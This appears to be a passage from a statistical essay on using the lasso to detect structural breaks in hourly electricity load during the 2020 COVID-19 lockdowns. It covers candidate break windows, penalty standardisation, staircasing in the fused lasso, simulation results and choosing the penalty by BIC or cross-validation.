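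The lasso's penalty gives some protection anyway, because one annual coefficient can describe a fall that recurs every spring, while break dummies need a new coefficient each year. The danger is greater with a short history. LinkedIn warns users of its forecasting software that, with only one year of data, a very flexible trend can be confused with the yearly pattern. *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (Hosseini, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar confusion in long series, where a method may fit a change in the yearly pattern as a change in trend, and suggests letting the yearly pattern change every two years or so.

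Restricting breaks to a window does not stop the break dummies from picking up other effects in spring 2020. If mild weather made demand fall faster that spring than in the four previous years, the dummies could capture the difference.

### Breaks outside the window

The model has no dummy for a break before 1 March 2020. Suppose Italian load had dropped by 3% in October 2019 for reasons unrelated to the virus. The lagged loads would carry much of the drop forward from hour to hour, but the first dummy that could correct the intercept is the one for 1 March. If the lasso selected that dummy, the 3% drop would look like an effect of the pandemic.

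A level shift at the start of the window is therefore suspect. One check is to start the window on 1 January 2020 instead, which adds 4,320 candidates, and see whether the selected date becomes earlier. Narajewski and Ziel report no results for other start dates.

Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, give a similar warning about tests at dates fixed in advance, such as a test of whether American monetary policy changed with the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They note that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, so economists commonly treat break dates as unknown.

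The restriction also depends on knowledge from outside the data. Narajewski and Ziel wrote in May 2020, when people already knew roughly when daily life in Europe had changed. A utility forecasting daily would have had to decide in early March that a break was likely, and it would have no similar information about when a change occurred if the news didn't report it.

### Why the window should open before the official event

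Demand doesn't always change on the day a rule takes effect. Narajewski and Ziel found that French load deviated from the path expected without shutdowns before the shutdowns began. They suggest that people and companies had reacted to the announcements and to advice from other countries, and note that organisers were already cancelling football matches and other big events. They also mention electricity exports and a cold spell as possible complications, but the cold spell began on 21 March, when France was already in lockdown, so it can't explain the early deviation. In Italy, by contrast, closing the schools and universities had no visible effect on load.

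If the window opens too late, the baseline has to account for the first days of the fall. Its annual terms include a dummy for each day of the year, so some of the fall may end up in the estimates for mid-March. The no-break scenario, the path simulated with all break coefficients set to zero, would then be too low, and the estimated effect of the lockdown too small. Opening the window too early does much less harm. Each extra day adds 72 candidates, but the model can still reject them using the old data.

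### Rules that keep breaks away from the end

Most other methods restrict break dates in the opposite way, by ruling out the latest part of the sample.

Ziel and Liu restrict the dates of their long-term terms indirectly. Each term is a curve that rises over two years, and they keep only curves that satisfy limits of 10% and 90% of full height. The wording is ambiguous, but presumably a curve must have risen by at least 10% at the end of the sample and by no more than 90% at the start. If the rise consists of two matching parabolas, it reaches 10% after a little over five months. A curve that started to rise on 1 March 2020 would have reached 0.8% by 15 April, so the rule would exclude it.

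Segmentation methods, which divide a series into regimes, usually require each regime to contain a minimum share of the observations. Boldea and Hall give 15% as the usual value, which allows up to five breaks. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of daily Airbnb bookings, uses 5%, or about 128 days. Even a 5% minimum is too large for the load data, because the period from 1 March to 15 April 2020 is only 2.9% of the sample.

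The minimum guards against the imprecise estimates that a short regime gives. With independent errors, the standard error of an estimated change in the mean is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the share of the sample before the break. This error is 15% larger for a break three-quarters of the way through than for one in the middle, and about three times as large for a break on 1 March 2020. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024), which tests for breaks in models of financial risk, reports simulations in which the tests detect breaks a quarter or three-quarters of the way through less often than breaks in the middle. Dropping the minimum is not a good solution for tests either, because Casini and Perron say that tests that search right up to the ends of the sample usually perform poorly in finite samples. Boldea and Hall suggest a variant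 of the lasso as one alternative for finding breaks near the ends, which gives some support to Narajewski and Ziel's choice of method.

Forecasting software often excludes breaks near the end of the sample, either by default or on request. Facebook's Prophet package spreads 25 candidate changes of slope over the first 80% of a series. According to *Trend Changepoints*, this leaves enough data to project the trend and avoids fitting chance fluctuations at the end. Users can change the percentage or supply their own dates.

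LinkedIn's algorithm, Silverkite, lets users rule out breaks in the final part of the data. Hosseini and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the last break and the slope after it strongly influence the forecast. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as preventing "extrapolation from limited data". In an example with hourly bicycle rentals and a two-week forecast, the 2021 paper places a candidate trend break every 15 days but allows none in the last 30 days, and no change in the seasonal pattern in the last 365 days. For forecasts a few months ahead, LinkedIn's documentation recommends having about two months of daily data after the last break, so that users can check the model against data from after the break.

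The table applies these rules to a sample that runs from 1 January 2016 to 15 April 2020.

| Rule | Latest permitted break |
|---|---|
| Narajewski and Ziel: only after 1 March 2020 | 15 April 2020 |
| Silverkite example: no trend break in the last 30 days | 16 March 2020 |
| LinkedIn: two months of data after the break | mid-February 2020 |
| Minimum regime of 5% | late January 2020 |
| Minimum regime of 15% | late August 2019 |
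| Prophet's default: first 80% of the sample | early June 2019 |
| Silverkite example: no seasonal break in the last 365 days | mid-April 2019 |

The software rules are stricter partly because they mostly concern changes of slope. A spurious 3% fall in the level makes every later forecast 3% too low. A spurious change in slope of 0.1 percentage points a day causes an error of the same size after a month, and one ten times as large after ten months.

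### Spurious and real breaks at the end of the sample

A spurious level shift does the most harm when it is dated near the end of the sample. Suppose that daily load averages 100 and fluctuates independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 3. A model with a level dummy for the last $m$ days forecasts the average of those days, which has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{m}$. If a method keeps the dummy only when this average is at least two standard errors from 100, a spurious shift that it keeps will put future forecasts off by at least 1 when $m = 36$ and at least 3 when $m = 4$.

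But ignoring a real break also increases forecast error most when the break is recent. *SynForecast* tested an exponential smoothing model with no dummy for the level shift on artificial monthly series. The model's average error, relative to the in-sample error of a simple seasonal forecast, was 0.81 without a shift, 0.96 with a shift six months before the forecast, and 2.25 with a shift one month before.

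Whether a recent break is worth modelling depends as much on its size as on its timing. In the example with daily load, a dummy with the correct start date reduces the expected squared forecast error if the true shift is larger than $3/\sqrt{m}$. A fall of 10 is therefore worth modelling after a single day, but a fall of 1 only after more than nine days. A fixed ban on breaks in the last month excludes both. It prevents many small mistakes, but after a collapse such as that of March 2020 it would leave the forecasts too high for weeks.

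Narajewski and Ziel could allow breaks up to the end of their window with little risk because they were not forecasting beyond 15 April. Their detailed comparison of weekly patterns uses the week from 30 March, so a spurious break in the last few days would hardly affect it. A utility that used the same candidates to forecast from 16 April would be taking a larger risk. Each of the 168 weekly-profile dummies that start in the final week equals 1 in only one hour of the sample. Such a dummy can fit that hour's error exactly, as an outlier dummy would, but it then applies the same correction to that hour of the week in every future week. Excluding breaks in the last seven days would remove 504 candidates, including all 168 of these, and leave 2,808.

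Another option is a separate method for recent breaks. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) re-estimates a load model every 1 January and requires each regime to last a minimum number of days. Between re-estimations, a detector monitors the forecast errors for a shift in level. The user sets the alarm threshold, and a threshold of 365 guarantees an average of at least 365 days before a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the response to a real break.

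## How the lasso chooses among candidate breaks

With hourly starting dates, Narajewski and Ziel's window leaves up to 3,312 candidate breaks, most of them presumably irrelevant. The lasso estimates all the coefficients, baseline and break alike, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t-\sum_j x_{tj}\,b_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $x_{tj}$ the value of regressor $j$ at time $t$, and $b_j$ its coefficient. The first part measures misfit and the second is the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is least squares, and with a large enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero. Narajewski and Ziel choose $\lambda$ with the BIC. Ziel and Liu write the objective without the factor $1/(2n)$, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.

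The penalty depends on the units of the regressors. If a regressor changes from megawatts to gigawatts, its coefficient becomes a thousand times larger, and so does its penalty. Ziel and Liu therefore standardise every column first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. (They do the same to the load itself, which again only rescales $\lambda$.) For a dummy that equals 1 in a share $s$ of all hours, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. A shift of size $b$ in the original units then has a penalty of

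$$\lambda\,\sqrt{s(1-s)}\;|b|.$$

Much of what follows comes from this formula.

### Updating one coefficient at a time

Ziel and Liu solve the lasso problem by coordinate descent, which adjusts each coefficient in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until the coefficients stop changing. Other researchers had already proposed this method for the lasso, but in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007) found that statisticians had largely ignored it and showed that it competes well with the established algorithm on large problems.

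To update coefficient $j$, the algorithm first subtracts from $y_t$ everything that the other regressors currently explain. This leaves the partial residual $r_t^{(j)}$. The new coefficient is

$$b_j \leftarrow S\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} x_{tj}\,r_t^{(j)},\ \lambda\Big), \qquad S(z,\lambda)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda,\,0).$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives this rule. The average inside $S$ is the least-squares coefficient of the partial residual on column $j$, because the column has a variance of 1. The function $S$, called soft thresholding, moves that coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it reaches zero.

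As a numerical example, suppose the only candidates are the three dummies from the earlier table of dates, all starting on 14 March 2020. The true shifts in log load are −0.10 at all hours, a further −0.04 at 7 am and a further −0.06 at 7 am on Sundays. The model has no lags, the data have no noise, and $\lambda = 0.001$. All coefficients start at zero.

The level dummy equals 1 in 792 of 37,608 hours, so its standard deviation is 0.1436. Log load is on average 0.1020 lower after the break than before it. With the dummy standardised, the least-squares coefficient is therefore −0.1020 × 0.1436 = −0.01465. Soft thresholding shrinks it to −0.01365, and dividing by 0.1436 gives −0.095 in the original units.

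The lasso next updates the coefficient on the 7 am dummy. With the level coefficient at −0.095, the partial residual at 7 am averages about −0.054. The dummy equals 1 in only 33 hours and has a standard deviation of 0.0296, so the threshold in the original units is 0.001/0.0296 = 0.034, and the coefficient becomes −0.020. The partial residual at 7 am on Sundays is now about −0.085, but the threshold for a dummy that equals 1 in five hours is 0.087, so that coefficient stays at zero. Further rounds move the level coefficient slightly, to −0.094, and the 7 am coefficient to −0.021.

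The lasso can set a coefficient to exactly zero because of the shape of its penalty. With a single standardised regressor, it minimises $\tfrac12(b-\hat b)^2+\lambda|b|$, where $\hat b$ is the least-squares coefficient. Moving $b$ slightly from zero towards $\hat b$ reduces the misfit at a rate of $|\hat b|$ and increases the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. If $|\hat b|$ is no larger than $\lambda$, the move does not lower the objective, so the coefficient stays at zero. A penalty on $b^2$ is almost flat near zero, so a small enough move towards $\hat b$ would always lower the objective if $\hat b$ is not zero.

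Coordinate descent reaches the lasso solution from any starting point because the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each coefficient. In an example by Friedman and colleagues with ten regressors and 442 patients, the algorithm took 14 steps. Many coefficients don't change from one round to the next, which keeps the rounds fast. Ziel and Liu use the R package glmnet, which solves the problem for a sequence of $\lambda$ values. It stops iterating once the updates are small enough, so its solutions are approximate (*Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency*, 2026).

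### Shrinkage, and what refitting changes

The table compares the lasso's answer in the example with a least-squares refit that uses only the dummies the lasso kept.

| Dummy | Hours in which it equals 1 | Threshold | True shift | Lasso | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 792 | 0.007 | −0.10 | −0.094 | −0.100 |
| 7 am | 33 | 0.034 | −0.04 | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Sunday 7 am | 5 | 0.087 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |

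Soft thresholding removes small coefficients and also shrinks the ones that survive. The level-shift coefficient shrinks little because its dummy covers many hours, while the 7 am coefficient shrinks by about half. Refitting restores the level shift fully but overestimates the 7 am shift, because the 7 am dummy now absorbs the Sunday effect that the lasso dropped. For 7 am on Sundays, the lasso gives a fall of 0.115 and the refit 0.149, compared with the full fall of 0.20.

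The thresholds are higher for rare dummies, but only in proportion to their standard errors. If hourly errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other coefficients are known, the threshold in this example is 3.9 standard errors for every dummy. A shift at one hour of the week has to be large for the lasso to select it, because an estimate from five observations is imprecise.

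Ziel and Liu regard shrinkage as an advantage because it reduces the uncertainty of the estimates and may improve forecasts. In *Vector Autoregressions with Parsimoniously Time Varying Parameters*, Callot and Kristensen (2014) give two reasons for refitting. It removes the bias towards zero, and it gives standard errors, although these ignore the uncertainty about which breaks to keep. Refitting also removes the shrinkage on spurious breaks, so it is safest when the selection is good. Narajewski and Ziel do not mention a refit. If they did not refit, their break coefficients are probably somewhat too small, though the lagged loads and other terms can partly compensate for this in the fitted path.

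### One level shift or 24 hourly shifts

The level, daily and weekly dummies overlap, so many combinations of them can represent the same fall in load with exactly the same fit. The lasso chooses the combination with the smallest penalty.

Suppose load falls by $\delta$ at every hour, and let $s$ be the share of the sample after the break. When $s$ is small, $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ is close to $\sqrt{s}$. One level dummy then costs $\lambda\delta\sqrt{s}$. Each hour-of-day dummy covers a twenty-fourth of the same hours and costs $\lambda\delta\sqrt{s/24}$. Using all 24 costs

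$$24\,\lambda\,\delta\,\sqrt{s/24}=\sqrt{24}\;\lambda\,\delta\,\sqrt{s},$$

which is $\sqrt{24}$, or 4.9, times as much as the level dummy. (For a break on 14 March 2020, the exact ratio is 4.95.) The lasso therefore describes a uniform fall as a level shift, as a person would.

Now suppose that load falls by $\delta$ at only $m$ hours of the day. One description uses $m$ hourly dummies. The other uses a level shift and cancels it at the remaining $24-m$ hours. Measured in units of what one hourly dummy costs, the first costs $m$ and the second $\sqrt{24}+(24-m)$. The second is cheaper when

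$$m>\frac{24+\sqrt{24}}{2}\approx 14.4,$$

so from 15 hours upwards. A method that simply counted coefficients would switch at 13. Between the two descriptions there are mixtures, with a partial level shift and corrections at all 24 hours, but the penalty changes in a straight line from one to the other and so no mixture is cheaper than both.

If the hours shift by different amounts, the same calculation shows that the level coefficient is non-zero only if at least 15 of the 24 hours shift in the same direction. It then equals the 15th largest of those shifts. Suppose load falls by 0.15 at ten hours, by 0.10 at eight and by 0.02 at the six evening hours. The level coefficient is −0.10, which happens to match the average fall of about 0.10. If load had fallen by 0.05 at the eight hours instead, the level coefficient would be −0.05 and the average fall 0.084. The lasso's level coefficient therefore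 does not estimate the average effect of a lockdown.

The same reasoning applies to the hours of the week. The lasso penalty for describing a shift at 7 am on all seven days is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.6, times as large with weekly dummies as with one daily dummy. If only working days shift, the penalty is 5 units with five weekly dummies and 4.6 with a daily dummy plus offsets for Saturday and Sunday.

These results assume that the descriptions fit equally well, that all the dummies start on the same date, and that the period after the break is short. The last assumption is not very restrictive, because the switch stays at 15 hours until that period makes up about a third of the sample. With noisy data, the lasso gives up some fit to reduce the penalty, so the switch may not happen at exactly 15 hours.

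The results also depend on using ordinary dummies. With cumulative dummies, the penalty for a uniform fall is the same, because the first cumulative dummy is the level dummy. For a fall between 8 am and noon, the penalty on the two cumulative dummies is 1.9 times that on the four ordinary ones, because the cumulative dummies cover 16 and 12 hours of the day. The lasso penalises the size of standardised coefficients, so their number matters only indirectly.

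### A penalty on the total variation of the level

The choice among dates has a simple interpretation if only level dummies are on offer. Let $\mu_t$ be the fitted level at time $t$. Each level dummy's coefficient is the jump in that level on its starting date, $\alpha_t=\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}$. Without standardisation, the penalty is therefore

$$\lambda\sum_{t\ge 2}|\alpha_t|=\lambda\sum_{t\ge2}|\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}|.$$

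The sum on the right is the total variation of the level, the total distance it moves up and down. Statisticians call an estimator with this penalty a fused lasso because it joins neighbouring time points into segments with the same level, though the original fused lasso also penalises the levels themselves. In a model with lags, like Narajewski and Ziel's, the penalty applies to jumps in the intercept.

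Writing the problem with step dummies makes it better suited to ordinary coordinate descent. Friedman and colleagues found that the algorithm can get stuck when it works directly on the levels. In one of their examples, two neighbouring levels should both have been −1.05 but stopped at −0.69, because moving either alone would have opened a penalised gap between them. With step dummies, changing one coefficient shifts all later levels together, and the penalty is again a sum of separate terms.

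Total variation can mislead a search for breaks because it doesn't count steps. A fall from 100 to 90 has a total variation of 10 whether it happens in one step or five, provided the level never rises on the way. If load happened to be 96 on the day before the fall, a path through 100, 96 and 90 fits better than a single drop and has the same penalty. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, use this argument to explain why the lasso often replaces a single true break with a small staircase. The BIC penalises each coefficient, but it only chooses $\lambda$ and can't remove individual steps from the solution.

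Standardising the columns barely changes how the lasso penalises one large break relative to two smaller ones nearby. With standardised columns, the penalty on a drop of 0.10 on 14 March is 0.05% larger than the combined penalty on two drops of 0.05, on 12 and 16 March.

### Breaks near the end of the sample

Standardising the dummies matters for breaks near the ends of a sample. Without it, random noise produces its largest apparent steps in the middle, where a step dummy has the most variance, and this can draw the selected date away from a true break near either end.

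Bleakley and Vert (2011), in *The group fused Lasso for multiple change-point detection*, study several series that share a break. Their method combines each date's jumps in all the series into one penalty term, so that a break appears in all of them or in none. They prove that, with equal penalties for all dates, each position of a single true break has a critical noise level. As the number of series grows, the probability that the first date selected is correct approaches 1 if the noise is below that level and 0 if it is above.

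The critical noise level falls steeply as the break nears either end of the series. For series of 1,567 daily values, the formula gives a maximum noise standard deviation of 17 times the typical jump when the break is three-quarters of the way through, and 1.2 times when it is on 14 March 2020.

Bleakley and Vert correct this by multiplying the penalty on a jump after observation $i$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{i\,(n-i)}{n}}.$$

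The weights reduce the penalty on jumps near the ends of the series. With them, the first date selected is correct with probability approaching 1, wherever the break lies and whatever the noise level. In simulations with series of 100 values, adding more series made the weighted method more accurate for late breaks but made the unweighted method less accurate for breaks beyond position 80, as the theory predicts for the simulated noise level. Weights also helped with nine breaks, a case the proof doesn't cover.

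The weight is proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, the standard deviation of the step dummy, so standardising the columns, as Ziel and Liu do, applies the same correction. The correction matters a great deal when every candidate break lies in the last 3% of the sample.

### Neighbouring dates are almost indistinguishable

Level dummies that start on 14 and 15 March 2020 differ in only 24 of 37,608 hours, and their correlation is 0.984. Dummies that start one hour apart have a correlation of 0.9994. For comparison, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz cite a result that guarantees the lasso finds the right regressors in large samples if no two have a correlation above 1/7.

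They conclude that no method can reliably identify exact break dates in this setting unless the noise vanishes or the jumps grow with the sample. A more realistic goal is to find an approximate date. For a large fall, a few days of data usually rule out dates that are far off, but if the lasso selects a break on 15 March, that is weak evidence against a break on 14 March. Neighbouring dummies become easier to tell apart towards the end of the sample because they share fewer hours. The correlation between the dummies for 14 and 15 April is only 0.71, though with one or two days of data there is also less evidence for either date.

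### Why two falls in a row are a problem

The lasso can fail to date breaks even approximately when a series falls twice in a row. Rojas and Wahlberg (2014), in *On Change Point Detection Using the Fused Lasso Method*, study a level with a few jumps and independent normal noise. They ask whether, as the sample grows, every selected break lies close to a true one and every true break lies close to a selected one, where "close" means within a small fixed share of the sample. If upward and downward jumps alternate, a suitable $\lambda$ achieves this with a probability approaching 1. They prove that no $\lambda$ does so if two successive jumps have the same direction.

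The reason lies in how the penalty distorts the fitted levels. Between two selected breaks that are $L$ observations apart, the fitted level equals the average of the data plus

$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\,(\text{sign of the next jump}-\text{sign of the previous jump}),$$

where $\lambda$ now multiplies the total variation in an objective with half the sum of squared errors. A segment between a rise and a fall is a peak, and its level comes out $2\lambda/L$ too low. A trough comes out too high by the same amount. Between two falls, the two signs cancel and there is no distortion.

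However, the distortion prevents spurious breaks. At the lasso solution, the running sum of fitted minus actual values from the start of the sample must stay between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and it touches the upper limit at each rise and the lower limit at each fall. Between a rise and a fall, the distortion moves the sum steadily from one limit to the other, so it spends most of the segment well away from both. Between two falls, the sum starts and ends at the lower limit with no distortion to move it away, so it wanders at random. The chance that such a walk never crosses the limit is only about 1 in $L$, and the lasso has to insert another break wherever it would cross.

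Rojas and Wahlberg illustrate this with 4,000 observations and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The method found both breaks with reasonable precision when the level went from 1 to 2 and back to 1, but it added a false break in the middle segment when the level went from 1 to 2 to 3.

Italy's lockdown followed the second pattern, but downwards. The government tightened restrictions in four stages. Narajewski and Ziel found that load fell clearly below the no-break path shortly after the third stage, the closure of non-essential shops and businesses, and fell further after the fourth, which halted non-essential production. Since their sample ends before reopening, it contains no large upward shift between or after these falls. Any additional steps that the lasso placed between the falls could reflect businesses closing gradually or be artefacts of the penalty, and the dates of the steps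 would not be enough to distinguish the two.

The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the electricity model, which has lags, profile dummies and standardised columns. Standardising replaces the constant limits on the running sum with curved ones, which leaves some room between two falls. If the falls come 35 and 24 days before the end of the sample, with the same $\lambda$ and noise as in the earlier example, the room halfway between them is about half the standard deviation of one hourly error. The running sum typically varies by eight of these standard deviations, so the problem is likely to remain.

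A larger $\lambda$ doesn't solve this problem, since the distortion between two falls is zero for any $\lambda$. *How to Monitor and Mitigate Stair-Casing in L1 Trend Filtering* (Rojas and Wahlberg, 2014) proposes a remedy for a related method that looks for changes in slope. In large samples, the first and last breaks that method detects are genuine, so the remedy is to keep them and rerun the method on the data between them. In the paper's example with 10,000 observations, this removed the false break. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz list several other ways to remove false breaks afterwards.

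How much it matters that the lasso selects the wrong breaks depends on how the results are used. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe the fused lasso as a "signal approximator" that can estimate the path of the level well even when it gets the number of breaks wrong. Narajewski and Ziel compare paths of demand, so a few extra steps in the same direction matter little. The selected dates are much less reliable as evidence of the days on which each restriction took effect.

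### True and false selections in simulations

Callot and Kristensen measured how often the lasso finds the right breaks. They simulated series of 100 observations in which the coefficient on one regressor changed at certain dates, and included a candidate break at every date. They chose $\lambda$ with the BIC and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. The table shows averages per series. Single breaks have size 1 unless noted otherwise, and a selected break counts as correct only if its date is exactly right.

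| True breaks | Breaks kept | Correct | False | Detection rate | False selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | – | 0.14 | – | 0.1% |
| One, after 10% of the sample | 3.7 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 77% | 3.0% |
| One, halfway | 3.3 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 79% | 2.6% |
| One, after 90% of the sample | 3.4 | 0.72 | 2.7 | 72% | 2.7% |
| One, halfway, size 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.3% |
| One, halfway, size 10 | 3.9 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 99% | 3.0% |
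| Three | 8.4 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 78% | 6.3% |
| Nine | 19.5 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 75% | 14% |

The lasso rarely selected breaks in a stable series, averaging only 0.006 with 1,000 observations. But when there was a real break of size 1 or more, it also selected between two and three false ones. Some of these must be breaks placed close to the true date or extra steps around it, since Callot and Kristensen note that several estimated paths adjusted gradually instead of in one jump. This fits Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's explanation of staircases. In the experiments with several breaks, about two-thirds of the selected breaks were false, even though the coefficient switched back and forth between 0 and 1, which is the favourable case in Rojas and Wahlberg's theory.

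With one break halfway through, refitting by least squares reduced the average prediction error from 0.079 to 0.073. With nine breaks, it reduced the prediction error from 0.187 to 0.180 but increased the error in the coefficients from 0.439 to 0.501. With no break, it made both errors slightly larger.

The detection rate depended heavily on the size of the break but hardly on where it was. The lasso should therefore find a fall in demand as large as Italy's, but it could easily miss a small change at a single hour of the week. The rates themselves don't apply to the electricity model, because the simulations are much simpler, with independent observations and one regressor.

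Callot and Kristensen also applied the method to American monetary policy between 1954 and 2014, to see how the central bank's interest rate responded to inflation and output. In 239 quarters of data, the lasso kept 67 breaks in four coefficients, 38 of them in the response to the previous quarter's inflation. Judging by the simulations, the true number is probably much smaller.

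## Setting the lasso penalty with the Bayesian information criterion

How many breaks the lasso keeps depends on $\lambda$, which the examples so far simply fixed at 0.001. Narajewski and Ziel choose it with the BIC, as Ziel and Liu did for the earlier load model. For each value of $\lambda$, the score is

$$\text{BIC}(\lambda)=n\log\frac{\text{RSS}(\lambda)}{n}+k(\lambda)\log n,$$

where RSS is the residual sum of squares (the sum of squared errors over the sample) and $k$ is the number of non-zero coefficients. A lower score is better. The first term falls as the model fits more closely, and the second charges $\log n$ for every coefficient.

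The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the lasso on a grid of penalties, usually starting from one so large that every coefficient is zero. Each later value is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage. Some of Ziel's later load models use 20 values from 64 down to 0.5, each about 23% below the one before.
2. Count the non-zero coefficients at each $\lambda$.
3. Compute the BIC from that count and the RSS.
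4. Keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest score, together with its coefficients.

Estimation is fast. Ziel fitted a similar model to almost four years of hourly data in about half a minute on a laptop, including the choice of $\lambda$.

In Ziel and Liu's illustration with the weekly load pattern, the number of non-zero coefficients rose from 28 to 43, 80 and 101 as they halved $\lambda$ three times. With $n = 37{,}608$, as in the 2020 sample, $\log n$ is about 10.5. The penalty for the last 21 coefficients would be 221, so including them would lower the score only if they reduced the RSS by at least 0.59%.

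Ziel and Liu describe the BIC as a conservative criterion that avoids overfitting, but they concede that related criteria might forecast better. Narajewski and Ziel report neither the $\lambda$ they chose nor the number of break dummies they kept.

### Why the number of non-zero coefficients is the right count

It is not obvious that $k$ should be the number of non-zero coefficients, because a method that searches thousands of candidates will find some that happen to fit the noise. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, give the example of picking the regressor most correlated with the data and then fitting a regression on it alone. The model has one coefficient, but the search makes it more flexible than a regression on one regressor chosen in advance.

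Statisticians measure this flexibility by the degrees of freedom,

$$\text{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\operatorname{cov}(\hat y_t,\,y_t),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the fitted value and $\sigma^2$ the error variance. The more closely the fitted values follow the noise in the data, the larger the covariances. For least squares on $p$ linearly independent regressors chosen in advance, the sum is exactly $p$.

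Zou and colleagues proved that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, explains that choosing the regressors from the data adds degrees of freedom, but the lasso's shrinkage of their coefficients removes exactly as many on average. He also simulated best-subset selection by least squares, which has no shrinkage, with ten candidate regressors and 20 observations. When the chosen subset contained slightly fewer than three regressors on average, the fit used about nine degrees of freedom.

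The BIC should use the residual sum of squares (RSS) from the lasso fit. If a modeller refits the selected dummies by least squares and uses the RSS from that refit, the number of selected dummies no longer accounts for the flexibility gained by searching among the candidates.

When dummies overlap, the degrees of freedom equal the rank of the selected columns, which leaves out redundant ones, according to *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011). A level dummy and all 24 hourly dummies with the same start date would count as 24, not 25. This small correction should rarely matter here, because the lasso usually sets the level coefficient equal to the shift at one of the hours, and the dummy for that hour then drops out.

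The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ and the regressors are fixed in advance and that the errors are independent and normal. The load model does not meet the first assumption, because some regressors are past loads and the modeller chooses $\lambda$ from the data used to fit the model. The theorem justifies the count $k$ but not the factor $\log n$ that multiplies it, which Zou and colleagues took from the usual definition of the BIC.

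### Cross-validation on time-ordered data

The usual alternative is cross-validation. Wu and Wang (2019), in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*, describe the common version, which divides the observations at random into five or ten groups, predicts each group from a model fitted to the others, and chooses the $\lambda$ with the smallest prediction error. They note that this $\lambda$ tends to be too small to identify the right regressors, so the model tends to keep too many.

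The problem is worse with time-ordered data. When cross-validation assigns hours to groups at random, most of the hours next to a held-out hour are in the training data. If load was low by chance for a few days, a break dummy that fits those days will also predict the held-out hours among them, so it will look useful.

Dividing the sample into ten consecutive blocks avoids this, but each block has about 157 days, so all the candidate breaks after 1 March 2020 fall in the last one. When that block is held out, every break dummy is zero in the training data and the model can't estimate its coefficient. When any other block is held out, the dummies are zero in the held-out data. Cross-validation would therefore choose $\lambda$ without any evidence about the breaks. The BIC uses the whole sample for both estimation and selection, which Ziel and Liu count as an advantage.

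Cross-validation can also go wrong when the breaks are easy to see. Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, study a version that fits a series of constant levels to the odd-numbered observations and predicts the even-numbered ones, then does the reverse. Suppose a long series without noise stands at 1, falls to 0 for nine observations and then jumps to 10. If the jump comes between an odd observation and the even one after it, the fit to each half of the data predicts one point using the level from the wrong side of the jump. With both breaks in the model, the squared errors add up to 200. With only the larger break, they add up to about 190, because one of the two bad predictions is now 1 instead of 0, which is closer to the true value of 10. Cross-validation therefore chooses the model that leaves out the smaller break, even though that break is real.

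Pein and Shah show that the same weakness can produce too many breaks in other series. One of their remedies is to use absolute errors, which in this example add up to 20 with both breaks and 27 with one. Their results are for least-squares segmentation, so they apply to the lasso only by analogy.

### How large a shift has to be

Suppose first that the break date is known and that the modeller fits the dummy by least squares. If the dummy equals 1 in $m$ hours and the true shift is $\delta$, leaving it out adds about $m\delta^2$ to the RSS. The BIC favours including it if this exceeds about $\sigma^2\log n$, that is, if

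$$|\delta|>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With $n = 37{,}608$, the thresholds are as follows.

| Dummy | Hours in which it equals 1 | Threshold | Shift kept in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, for 30 days | 720 | 0.12 σ | 0.18 σ |
| One hour of the day, for 30 days | 30 | 0.59 σ | 0.89 σ |
| One hour of the week, for four weeks | 4 | 1.6 σ | 2.4 σ |

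The threshold is 3.25 standard errors in every row. The lasso keeps a shift of exactly that size in about half of samples, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. For a given change in the intercept, weekly-profile shifts are therefore the least likely to be kept.

Some shifts are still large enough for the criterion to keep. The late start on Italian Sundays lowered log load at 7 am by about 0.095. Four Sundays of data would be enough to keep a dummy for this shift unless the standard deviation of the model's hour-ahead errors exceeded about 6% of load.

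Level shifts are harder to detect than the table suggests, because the lagged loads magnify a small change in the intercept. If the lag coefficients add up to 0.98, an intercept shift of only about 0.2% produces a permanent 10% fall in load. With hour-ahead errors of 1%, that shift is 0.2 σ, which is not far above the threshold.

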